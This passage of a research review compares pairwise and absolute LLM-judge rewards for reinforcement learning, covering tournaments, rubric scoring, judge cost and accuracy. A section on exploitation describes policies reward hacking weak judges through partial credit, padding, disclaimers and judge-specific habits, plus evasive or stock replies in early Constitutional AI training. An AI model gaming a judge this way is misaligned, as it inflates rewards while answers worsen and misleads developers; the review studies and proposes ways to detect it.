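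| Repeats | Pairs, one epoch | Pairs, two epochs | Groups of four, one epoch | Groups of four, two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

With pairs, three repeats gave the best result after one epoch and the worst after two. With groups of four, three repeats did much worse than two or four after both epochs. Yang and colleagues suggest that knockout pairs suit early training, when the rollouts differ a lot, and that larger groups suit later training. This might explain some of the pattern, but not why three repeats did worse than both two and four.

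A simpler explanation is that training runs vary by chance. The researchers report one run per setting unless they say otherwise. They evaluated some finished policies three times and got nearly identical scores, but that shows only that the evaluation is repeatable. To measure how much training varies by chance, they would have had to repeat it from the same starting point with different random seeds.

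The best tournament score is also the highest of ten, so it is a poor estimate of what a developer could expect from one run. The ten tournament runs average 47.1 after one epoch and 51.8 after two, only about one point above the pairwise run each time. After two epochs, four of the ten scored lower than the pairwise run. The paper's headline improvement of 4.52 points is the gap between the best tournament and the pairwise run. The best tournament beat GDPO, which scored slightly higher than the pairwise run, by 4.38 points.

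If chance alone can move a score by several points, it could explain the pairwise run's 3.5-point lead over explicit scoring after one epoch, but it is less likely to explain the run's 18-point lead over implicit scoring after two epochs.

### Results with other judges

Qwen2.5-72B both supplied the rewards and graded the policies on Deep Research Bench. A policy could therefore raise its test score by learning what this judge scores highly, without writing better reports. To check for this, Yang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-30B, grade the policies from the end of the first epoch. They also report results on HealthBench Professional, a medical test.

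| Reward in training | Graded by the training judge | Graded by the other judge | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.13 | 14.12 | 47.26 |
| Implicit | 38.60 | 30.45 | 50.39 |
| Explicit | 42.79 | 24.22 | 50.55 |
| GDPO | 40.61 | 33.53 | 48.21 |
| Pairwise | 46.25 | 35.50 | 51.69 |
| Tournaments of pairs, 1–4 repeats | 42.40–52.28 | 38.64–43.06 | 51.05–52.54 |

The explicit policy did better than the implicit one according to the training judge but worse according to the other judge, so some of its apparent improvement was probably specific to the training judge. The pairwise policy stayed ahead of every policy trained on absolute scores, although its lead over GDPO shrank from 5.6 to 2.0 points. All four tournaments did better still on Deep Research Bench, but the one with three repeats, which the training judge rated highest, came third.

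This is good evidence that the advantage of comparisons does not come only from optimizing for one judge, though the evidence is not fully independent because both judges are Qwen models. The check also covers only the first epoch, so it can't show whether GDPO's later improvement would also appear under the second judge. On HealthBench Professional, all the differences between trained policies are small.

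The researchers repeated part of the experiment twice, once with a smaller policy of 3 billion parameters and once with the original policy but Qwen3-30B as the judge. Both times, every tournament beat both implicit and explicit scoring after each epoch, which is more convincing than one high score. But in both experiments, the policies trained on absolute judgments scored higher in the second epoch than in the first, so the decline in the main experiment isn't typical of absolute scoring. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, explicit scoring reached 47.65 and the tournaments ranged from 49.28 to 55.75. Neither experiment included GDPO or ordinary win rates.

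### Comparing each rollout with an anchor

Jia and colleagues also trained policies with both formats, using the OpenRS judge, but they compared the rollouts with a single anchor instead of with each other. This way of comparing comes from *Writing-Zero* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. It picks the anchor at random from the group of rollouts, so the standard rises as the policy improves.

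An anchor chosen at random from eight rollouts will be the best or worst of them a quarter of the time. If the judge outputs only which response wins, the other seven then all get the same reward, which doesn't show which of them are better. OpenRS reduces this problem by using the weighted average of its marks, so a rollout that loses narrowly gets a higher reward than one that loses badly.

The policy was an in-house model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active at a time. The researchers kept the starting model and training data the same and changed only the source of the reward. The baseline was an ordinary preference model, also called a scalar reward model.

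| Test | Scalar reward model | Absolute OpenRS | Pairwise OpenRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging creative writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (factual questions) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

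The pairwise policy scored higher than the absolute one on four of the five tests. More than half of its average lead comes from JudgeMark-v2, which measures how well a model judges other models' writing. Without that test, the lead falls from 1.9 points to about 1.2, and the absolute policy does no better than the one trained with the scalar reward model. Most of the remaining lead comes from IFScale and Chinese SimpleQA, which have requirements or answers that can be checked, so the lead there is less likely to reflect a judge's taste.

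As in the benchmark tests, the pairwise judge could choose criteria to suit the differences between the two responses. The improvement may come from those better criteria, from comparison itself, or from both. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one policy model. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance if training varies as much as it seems to have in the tournament experiments.

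The researchers tracked two measures during the pairwise run. One was the share of comparisons that ended in a tie, which levelled off at about 45% by step 70 of 149. They see this as useful filtering, since they drop a prompt if too many of its comparisons tie.

The other measure was the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many next words and low when it nearly always picks the same ones. Entropy fell at first, then rose and settled at a higher level. Jia and colleagues say that it usually keeps falling in ordinary training on human feedback. They connect the rise with the policy's more emotional and opinionated answers. They don't compare it with the entropy of the absolute run, so the format may not be the cause. The change in tone could also come from a bias in the judge, since Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive tone sways judges more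 when they compare responses.

### When rubric scores did as well

In a third set of runs, rubric scores and comparisons led to nearly equal results. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models on 7,500 chat prompts, with Qwen3-235B as the judge in every run. In the pairwise run, a rollout got a reward of 1 if the judge preferred it to a response written by GPT-4o, and 0 otherwise. In the rubric run, the judge gave each rollout one rating from 1 to 10, guided by a rubric that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for the prompt. Another run used the same scale without a rubric. The table gives average scores over five chat and writing benchmarks.

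| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.30 | 53.95 |
| Rating without a rubric | 35.79 | 62.99 |
| Comparison with GPT-4o's response | 39.94 | 66.97 |
| Rating with a rubric | 40.11 | 67.08 |

The rubric policies did as well as the pairwise policies, even though the test arguably favoured the pairwise ones. GPT-4o wrote the responses that the pairwise policies trained against, and it also graded the benchmarks, several of which use comparisons.

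In the middle two rows, comparing does four points better than scoring, but the pairwise judge was also given GPT-4o's response. Gunjal and colleagues found that a reference answer improves training even when the judge gives absolute ratings, so the extra text may account for the four points. A run in which the judge rates each rollout with GPT-4o's response in view would settle this, but it is missing. A run that used the rubric to compare rollouts would have been just as useful.

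The results for length don't consistently favour either format. On AlpacaEval, correcting for length lowered the score of the rubric-trained Llama policy by 6.1 points and the comparison-trained one by 2.3, which suggests that the rubric led Llama to write longer answers. With Qwen, the same correction raised both scores, by 3.5 points for the rubric-trained policy and 2.0 for the comparison-trained one.

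Huang and colleagues report each policy's best performance during two epochs of training, which could hide a decline later in the run. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, choosing the better of the two checkpoints would have hidden the implicit policy's collapse. Entropy also fell rapidly in the pairwise Llama run but not in the OpenRS run, so comparing responses doesn't by itself keep a policy's writing varied.

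Llama's average depended far more on how the training used the judge's feedback than on the format of the judgment. In the researchers' own method, the judge also writes criticisms of the rollouts, and the policy uses them to write improved versions. This raised Llama's average from 39.94 to 50.19, with the reward still coming from comparisons against GPT-4o's responses.

### An absolute judge trained on pairs

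The strongest claim for absolute scoring comes from a judge that learned to score from comparisons. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, intergroup relative preference modeling, which was called IRPO in the January 2026 version of the paper. For each pair in the training data, the judge scores the response that people preferred and the one they rejected several times each, without ever seeing the two together. In the variant that worked best, the judge earns a reward each time it scores the preferred response above the median score of the rejected one, or the rejected response below the median score of the preferred one.

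The size of the gap between the scores doesn't affect this reward. When the researchers rewarded wider gaps instead, the judge learned to give almost only 0s and 10s, and its training collapsed.

They then used the finished judge to train a policy on general reasoning questions, and compared the result with a policy trained by RRM, a judge that compares responses. The January version reports these scores:

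| Judge | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B (pairwise) | 56.4 | 41.0 |
| IRPO-7B (absolute) | 57.3 | 43.3 |

The absolute judge came out ahead by 0.9 and 2.3 points, but Song and colleagues took RRM's scores from the RRM paper instead of rerunning the training. RRM was also trained on about 420,000 examples, while their judge was trained on about 21,000. The January version is inconsistent about which judge it used, listing a 7-billion-parameter model in its table and a 32-billion-parameter one in its text. The result shows that an absolute judge can produce a competitive policy, at least on questions with checkable answers, but not that scoring was the reason for the lead.

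*IRPM* appeared at ICML in 2026, and the claims made for it vary in strength. Its abstract reports "substantial gains in post-training evaluations", while the lay summary on the conference website claims that it matches the accuracy of strong pairwise methods with a fraction of the computation.

### Earlier results that favour absolute scores

Absolute scores also did better in a 2023 experiment. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained policies to summarise text. One policy learned from a preference model trained on a judge's comparisons, as in constitutional AI. The same judge rated another policy's summaries from 1 to 10 during training, and those ratings were the reward. People who compared the two preferred the second policy's summaries 60% of the time.

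The judge model was the same, but the second policy was trained directly on its judgments, without a preference model in between. The preference model may have lost information or become out of date as the policy changed, as Bai and colleagues had warned. The result therefore supports querying the judge during training, which can also be done by having it compare rollouts, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

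*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) used a judge to score responses one at a time against a checklist written for each instruction. The researchers used the scores to pair better responses with worse ones, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the pairs with DPO. The checklist policy was the only one to improve on all five benchmarks, ahead of policies trained with reward models and with AI judges that had no checklist.

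This supports using specific criteria, but it is weak evidence on whether scoring beats comparison. The checklist scores were used only to form preferences between two responses, and the policy trained on those preferences. In addition, the AI judges did not have the checklist, so any difference in format came with a difference in guidance.

The table lists the results of all these training runs and the main ways they differ besides the judgment format. Scores from different studies are not comparable.

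| Study | Result | What else changed besides the format |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, pairwise and implicit | Pairwise 50.57, absolute 32.14 | How much the format reward counted |
| Yang and colleagues, pairwise and explicit | Pairwise 50.57, absolute 41.20, or 50.71 with GDPO | Number of verdicts per rollout; GDPO also changed the normalisation |
| Yang and colleagues, best tournament | Tournament 55.09, best absolute run 50.71 | Best of ten tournament settings; repeated judgments |
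| Jia and colleagues | Pairwise 71.3, absolute 69.4 | Pairwise criteria could depend on both responses |
| Huang and colleagues | Pairwise 39.94 and 66.97, absolute 40.11 and 67.08 | GPT-4o's response guided one judge, a rubric the other |
| Song and colleagues | Absolute ahead by 0.9 and 2.3 points | The judge's training data; pairwise scores came from another paper |
| Lee and colleagues | People preferred the policy trained on absolute scores 60% of the time | Only the pairwise run had a preference model |
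| Viswanathan and colleagues | Only the checklist policy improved on all five benchmarks | The AI judges had no checklist; DPO turned scores into pairs |

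## What policies learn to exploit as training goes on

Several of these training runs stopped after two passes through the data. Longer training gives a policy more chances to find responses that the judge overrates. The reward can then keep rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this exploitation in four GRPO runs with rubric rewards, each lasting five passes through the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical or scientific prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and kept the other settings the same. Every 25 steps, they had the policy answer 300 test prompts. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers against the same rubrics, but they did not use the panel's marks in training.

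### Credit that stronger judges would refuse

At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge credited but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint. They calculated what share of these criteria, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
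| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 19–28% throughout |

These figures are conservative in one respect, because one favourable vote from the panel was enough for a credit to count as valid. But they also reflect ordinary inconsistency in the judge. If the judge mistakenly credits a criterion on and off, it can count as new many times, whereas a criterion the policy has really learned to meet counts as new only once. The share could therefore rise somewhat just because real progress slows.

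The reward curves are clearer evidence of exploitation. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising almost to the end. On HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics and a different judge, the same policy's score also rose and then fell, from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and then to 27.7%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and still scored 31.6% at step 450.

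Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also exploited the weak judge. The rejected share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The researchers ran each setting only once, but the pattern appeared at all three sizes and in both subjects.

They also had GPT-5.4 explain why the training judge had been wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and found three recurring errors:

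- **Partial credit (36%).** The criterion has several parts and the judge accepts only some of them. A note that asks Marta to bring the dog in gets credit for "says when the dog barks and asks her to bring him in".
- **Inferred content (35%).** The judge credits something the response only implies. A note that mentions early shifts gets credit for saying that the barking keeps the writer awake.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The response is on the right topic but doesn't meet the actual requirement. A request for "quieter evenings" gets credit for asking Marta to bring the dog in after ten.

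Partial credit was common even though the grading prompt told the judge to accept a criterion only if the response met every part. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, and the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate items might prevent much of the partial credit, but the researchers did not test this.

Running a panel of frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write responses, and measured how much less probable those responses became when the rubric was removed. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as with it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. A developer with a weak judge could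 use the gap to decide when to stop training. If they relied on the training reward instead, they would continue to the end.

### Why criteria that ask for content favour length

Part of the problem remained even with a strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues took the final policy from the medical run with the strong judge and compared its answers with the untrained model's. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

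| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Medical answers became four times as long with the weak judge.

The judges without rubrics still had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions worked against long answers and may have lowered the overall rating, but they don't explain why the ratings for factual correctness and relevance also fell.

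The researchers classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts to find out what the rubrics rewarded. Criteria that require the response to contain something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to avoid errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

This imbalance favours length because an extra sentence can meet a criterion that asks for content but can't undo one already met. Suppose each point in an answer has a 10% chance of covering a required fact. An answer with 5 points covers that fact 41% of the time, and one with 15 points 79% of the time. The longer answer loses nothing for its unneeded points unless another criterion penalises them.

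Even then, the penalty may be too small. In the first rubric for the notes to Marta, going over 25 words subtracts 0.3 and naming the barking adds 0.7, so the policy scores higher if it uses extra words to name the barking.

During training, the share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. For a given prompt, longer answers tended to meet more content criteria, with a correlation of 0.53, but did no better on the others.

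Answers that met more content criteria also contained more false claims, because they made more claims in total. The proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the rubric score. These findings are correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not train another policy on rubrics that gave more weight to avoiding errors.

### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining problem to what the rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to the weighted sum, because meeting easy criteria can make up for missing an essential one. Sending a patient to hospital can earn the same score as reminding them to drink water, and the reminder is much easier to get right.

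A policy trained on a weighted sum answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion requires that the referral not be buried in a long text.

Before any training, the researchers checked what the reward favoured by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed, in points out of 100.

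| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rephrasing an answer without changing its meaning added about one point under each reward, so differences of that size mean little. An answer could lose its most important advice, mention one more relevant term and still score higher under the weighted sum.

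The researchers' proposed remedy, ProRubric, changes how the criteria combine. Before training, a language model sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision, such as ruling out an emergency, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. It rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause. This clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the response fail the group regardless of what else it contains. The judge then gives one yes-or-no verdict per group.

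Suppose a group has two equally weighted criteria, and the policy gets the hospital decision right 10% of the time and includes the reminder to drink 90% of the time. If the two scores are summed, a one-percentage-point improvement on either criterion adds half a point of the group's weight. If the response must meet both criteria and the two are independent, the expected credit is the product of the two probabilities. The policy then gains more by improving the hospital decision, where an extra percentage point adds 0.9 of a point, than the reminder, where it adds only 0.1.

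The next table gives results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs per reward. Coverage is the HealthBench score on each conversation's own criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria not used in the reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
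| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric plus one criterion for appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely improved their appropriateness. Grouping the criteria without rewording them improved it much more, even though those answers were longer. This is good evidence that shortening answers isn't enough and that how the verdicts are combined matters.

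But it doesn't show that length is harmless. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Every rubric-trained policy in the table wrote much longer answers than the untrained model and scored well below it on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so extra material can raise the reward.

The table also supports the explanation that criteria are missing. Adding one criterion to the plain sum helped almost as much as grouping. This criterion required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The researchers don't count it as part of their method because it closely resembles the physicians' criteria used in the test. Its weight was also large, at least a fifth of the original checklist's total. But ProRubric with the extra criterion did better than either change alone, so the two explanations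 are compatible.

ProRubric did no better than one overall score for the checklist, so a developer may not need to regroup the criteria. Grouping can also weaken the training signal. When the researchers put all the criteria in a single group, every rollout received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of rollouts.

In repeat runs with saved checkpoints, most of the drop in appropriateness under the weighted sum came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9. Under ProRubric, appropriateness was still 50.3 at step 50 but fell to 35.3 by step 300.

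The size of the measured loss depends on the judge. Under the weighted sum, the drop was 28 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores above, but 8 points when scored by Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. After training, Doubao-lite also accepted nearly half of the physicians' criteria in cases where DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not, up from about a quarter before. The policy seems to have learned to satisfy that family of judges in particular, as happened with the weak judge in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues.

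The effect also depends on the subject. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of four subjects and scored appropriateness on the same four general criteria for all of them. Two judges, given no rubric, also compared the weighted-sum policy's answers with the untrained model's. The last two columns leave out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

| Subject | Change in appropriateness, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Untrained model preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred by GPT-5.6-luna |
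|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

On writing tasks, training on a plain weighted sum produced a better policy by every measure in the table. On science tasks, the two judges disagreed almost completely about which answers were better. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the completeness worth the extra length, but GPT-5.6-luna did not.

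### Rubric training that shortened responses

A rubric reward can also make responses shorter. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026; not the Yang team that ran the tournaments) condensed HealthBench's criteria for tasks involving health data into 29 reusable ones. A language model selects the criteria that apply to each prompt, about 11 or 12 on average. The team trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on these criteria and compared the length of the final answers under several rewards.

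| Reward | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 683 |
| Five fixed criteria | 601 |
| Physicians' own criteria for each conversation | 425 |
| Health-SCORE | 364 |

One of the 29 criteria is that the response should not be long, redundant or verbose, which is a likely reason the answers became shorter. But Yang and colleagues did not train a policy without that criterion, and answers also became much shorter with the physicians' original criteria.

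The type of task may have mattered too. In one example, a user asked the model to turn a few facts about a child's ear infection into a clinical note. The original model added examination findings that the user hadn't mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum. The trained model kept to the facts and wrote a much shorter note. A criterion against making things up also discourages length in tasks where extra content is often invented.

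The policy also saw the selected criteria in its prompt during training, unlike the policies in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. It could therefore follow an instruction to be brief without first learning from the reward that shorter responses scored higher.

A policy can still exploit a rubric with short answers. Yang and colleagues warn that it could learn template phrases, or favour requirements a judge can easily detect and neglect clinically important ones. They recommend checking for this by using independent human-written criteria and reading the responses.

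### What policies learn from comparisons

Policies trained on comparisons can pick up similar habits. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers found that a constitutional AI policy trained for too long replied too harshly to harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance to most of those replies. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, the policy correctly said no but added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

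A reassuring sentence, like a medical disclaimer, fits almost any prompt of a certain kind. If many of the preferred responses contained such sentences, the preference model could have learned to score them highly wherever they occurred. The researchers did not test this explanation.

Crowdworkers' harmlessness ratings of a policy trained on human comparisons fell late in training. The researchers suspected that the policy was becoming more evasive, which the older labels in its training data had probably encouraged.

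Both policies exploited a fixed preference model that scored one response at a time, so their behaviour doesn't show how a policy would exploit a judge that compares rollouts during training.

Few studies have looked for exploitation of pairwise judges, so the lack of reports is not evidence that these judges are safe. Jia and colleagues' policy became more opinionated, and Moonshot AI's rubrics may favour confident answers, but neither team reported how often stronger judges would have reversed the training judge's verdicts as training continued.

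Some exploitation is likely when a judge compares responses, because an assertive tone sways judges in that setting, as Tripathi and colleagues found. A judge that prefers the more confident of two answers can keep rewarding extra confidence even when all the rollouts already sound overconfident, whereas a yes-or-no criterion rewards a disclaimer only once.

The same process could make answers shorter if the judge prefers answers without padding, because the more concise rollout would keep winning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna disagreed about science answers, which suggests that whether answers get shorter or longer would depend on which model is the judge.

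Mahmoud and colleagues' method for rubrics could be adapted to comparisons. At each checkpoint, the training judge would compare the policy's new responses with its earlier ones, and a panel of stronger models would judge the same pairs in both orders. If the panel reversed a growing share of the new responses' wins, that would suggest the policy is learning to exploit the judge. Win rates within a group can't reveal this, since they always average 0.5.

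## How cost and accuracy change as criteria are added

Splitting a compound criterion or adding a missing one can make a rubric harder to exploit, but each new criterion gives the judge more work and another chance to make a mistake. The amount of extra work depends on how the developer divides the rollouts and the rubric among judge calls.

### Counting the calls

The table shows the number of judge calls for a prompt with 8 rollouts and 6 rubric criteria, and for one with 16 rollouts and 20 criteria.

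| What the judge does in each call | Calls, 8 rollouts and 6 criteria | Responses read | Calls, 16 rollouts and 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores one response on the whole rubric | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Compares a pair on the whole rubric, one order | 28 | 56 | 120 |
| Scores one response on one criterion | 48 | 48 | 320 |
| Compares a pair on the whole rubric, both orders | 56 | 112 | 240 |
| Compares a rollout with an anchor on one criterion, both orders | 84 | 168 | 600 |
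| Compares a pair on one criterion, both orders | 336 | 672 | 4,800 |

If the judge considers one criterion per call, scoring n rollouts on k criteria takes nk calls, and comparing every pair in both orders takes n(n − 1)k. With eight rollouts, each added criterion therefore adds 8 calls for scoring and 56 for comparison. Comparison adds only 14 if the judge compares one anchor rollout with each of the other seven in both orders.

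Calls also differ in length. Each comparison prompt contains two responses, so the judge processes 56 responses over 28 comparisons, more than the 48 it processes when it scores every criterion separately. The difference matters most when the responses are long reports.

Developers can avoid the highest call counts by putting all the criteria in one prompt. OpenRS scores a pair this way, so it would need 14 calls instead of 84 to compare seven rollouts with an anchor in both orders.

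### How long the training took

Yang and colleagues recorded the judge calls and training time for their research policies, with eight rollouts per question.

| Reward | Judge calls per question | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11.48 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.65 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.91 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.77 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.05 |
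| Every pair | 28 | 88.59 |

Comparing every pair took nearly eight times as long as absolute scoring, and three tournaments took nearly six times as long. The number of calls accounts for little of the difference. A single tournament used fewer calls than the table lists for absolute scoring but took five times as long. Each extra tournament added only about 4.5 hours, so roughly 55 hours of the single-tournament run came from something other than the tournament itself.

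The figure of 8 calls for absolute scoring is also misleading, because three of the five methods in that row scored each rubric item separately. With five to seven items per question, they needed 40 to 56 calls. Even if the other two methods had taken no time, these three could have averaged at most 19 hours, so they were much faster than a tournament with only seven calls.

Policies trained on comparisons may have written longer answers or searched the web more often, which would slow down both the rollouts and the judging. The timings can't confirm this. They show that training on comparisons was slow in this system, but a developer can't use them to predict how much time an extra criterion would add.

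### Checking one principle per comparison

In Constitutional AI, the judge applies only one principle to each pair, so adding principles doesn't increase the number of calls. Applying all 16 principles to each of the 182,831 harmlessness pairs in 2022 would have taken about 2.9 million comparisons.

The saving means that each label reflects only one of the 16 principles. Suppose one response in a pair has a fault that only one principle covers. When the judge applies that principle, it gives the better response a label of 0.95. Under each of the other 15, it gives 0.50, which means no preference. Over many similar pairs, the average label is 0.53, and a preference model fits it best with a gap of 0.11 between the two responses' scores. If the judge had applied the relevant principle every time, the gap would have been 2.94.

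As principles are added, each one guides fewer labels. With 16 principles, each guides about 11,400 labels, but with 100 each would guide only about 1,800. The 2022 principles overlap a great deal, so the judge probably had several chances to notice a common kind of harm. A rare or very specific requirement is affected more because fewer other principles cover it.

A developer could also sample criteria from a long rubric. Under GRPO, the judge would have to check every rollout for a prompt against the same sample, since otherwise a rollout could get a higher reward just because its criteria were easier.

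### What separate verdicts cost

Judging each criterion separately can increase the number of requests by a much larger factor than it increases the cost. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive language models judge responses from seven benchmarks with human labels. Each model first judged one criterion per request, then eight days later judged the same responses with the whole rubric in one request. Separate judging took 5,003 requests, compared with 1,021 for whole-rubric judging.

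| Judge | One criterion per request | Whole rubric per request | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 1.23 |

Judging the criteria separately took nearly five times as many requests as judging them together, but cost less than twice as much. The researchers think this is mainly because the judge reasons about each criterion and explains its verdict under either method, and that output makes up most of the bill. Luna and DeepSeek also benefited from prompt caching, a discount on opening text that many requests share. Without it, separate judging would have cost 2.36 times as much for Luna. DeepSeek's cost ratio is less reliable because different hosting companies handled its two runs.

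The cost ratio rose more slowly than the number of criteria. For Gemini, judging criteria separately cost 1.33 times as much as judging them together on a set with 2 criteria per response, and 2.47 times as much on a set with 10. The separate requests put the criterion before the response, so the cache could not reuse the response's text. Putting the response first might save more.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which read all the criteria in one request and return only a probability for each permitted answer. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet they were clearly more accurate than either decision model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. A developer could therefore afford to check many more criteria with a decision model. Having a language model double-check the results would have limited value, because the inexpensive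 language models repeated more than 85% of the decision models' most confident errors. The study measured agreement with human labels and did not use either decision model to train a policy.

However, a judge that needs little compute has worked in training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares a policy trained with a probe in a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to one trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts. The policy trained with the probe rose from 0.232 to 0.643 on science rubrics, while the other reached 0.594. The larger judge needed 10.7 times as much judging time. Separate verdicts evidently take much less time when the judge doesn't have to write anything.

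### Whether separate verdicts are more accurate

Rao and Callison-Burch found no general advantage in having a judge read one criterion at a time. The table shows the change in each judge's accuracy, in percentage points, when it read the whole rubric instead. Positive numbers mean the judge was more accurate with the whole rubric.

| Responses | Criteria per response | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
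|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical replies (HealthBench) | 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 3 | −5.3 | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 4 | 0.0 | −4.5 | +2.5 |
| Dialogue replies (USR-TC) | 5 | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Dialogue replies (USR-PC) | 5 | −2.7 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Learner essays (ELLIPSE) | 6 | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
| Chemistry answers (RiceChem) | 6.8 | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
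| Dialogue turns (FED) | 8 | +3.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 10 | 0.0 | −2.6 | +3.0 |

Only four of the 27 changes were statistically clear. Reading the whole rubric helped Luna and Gemini with the essays, but hurt Luna on the long answers and Gemini on the assistant replies. Another 16 changes were small enough for the researchers to count the two methods as equal, and the remaining seven were inconclusive.

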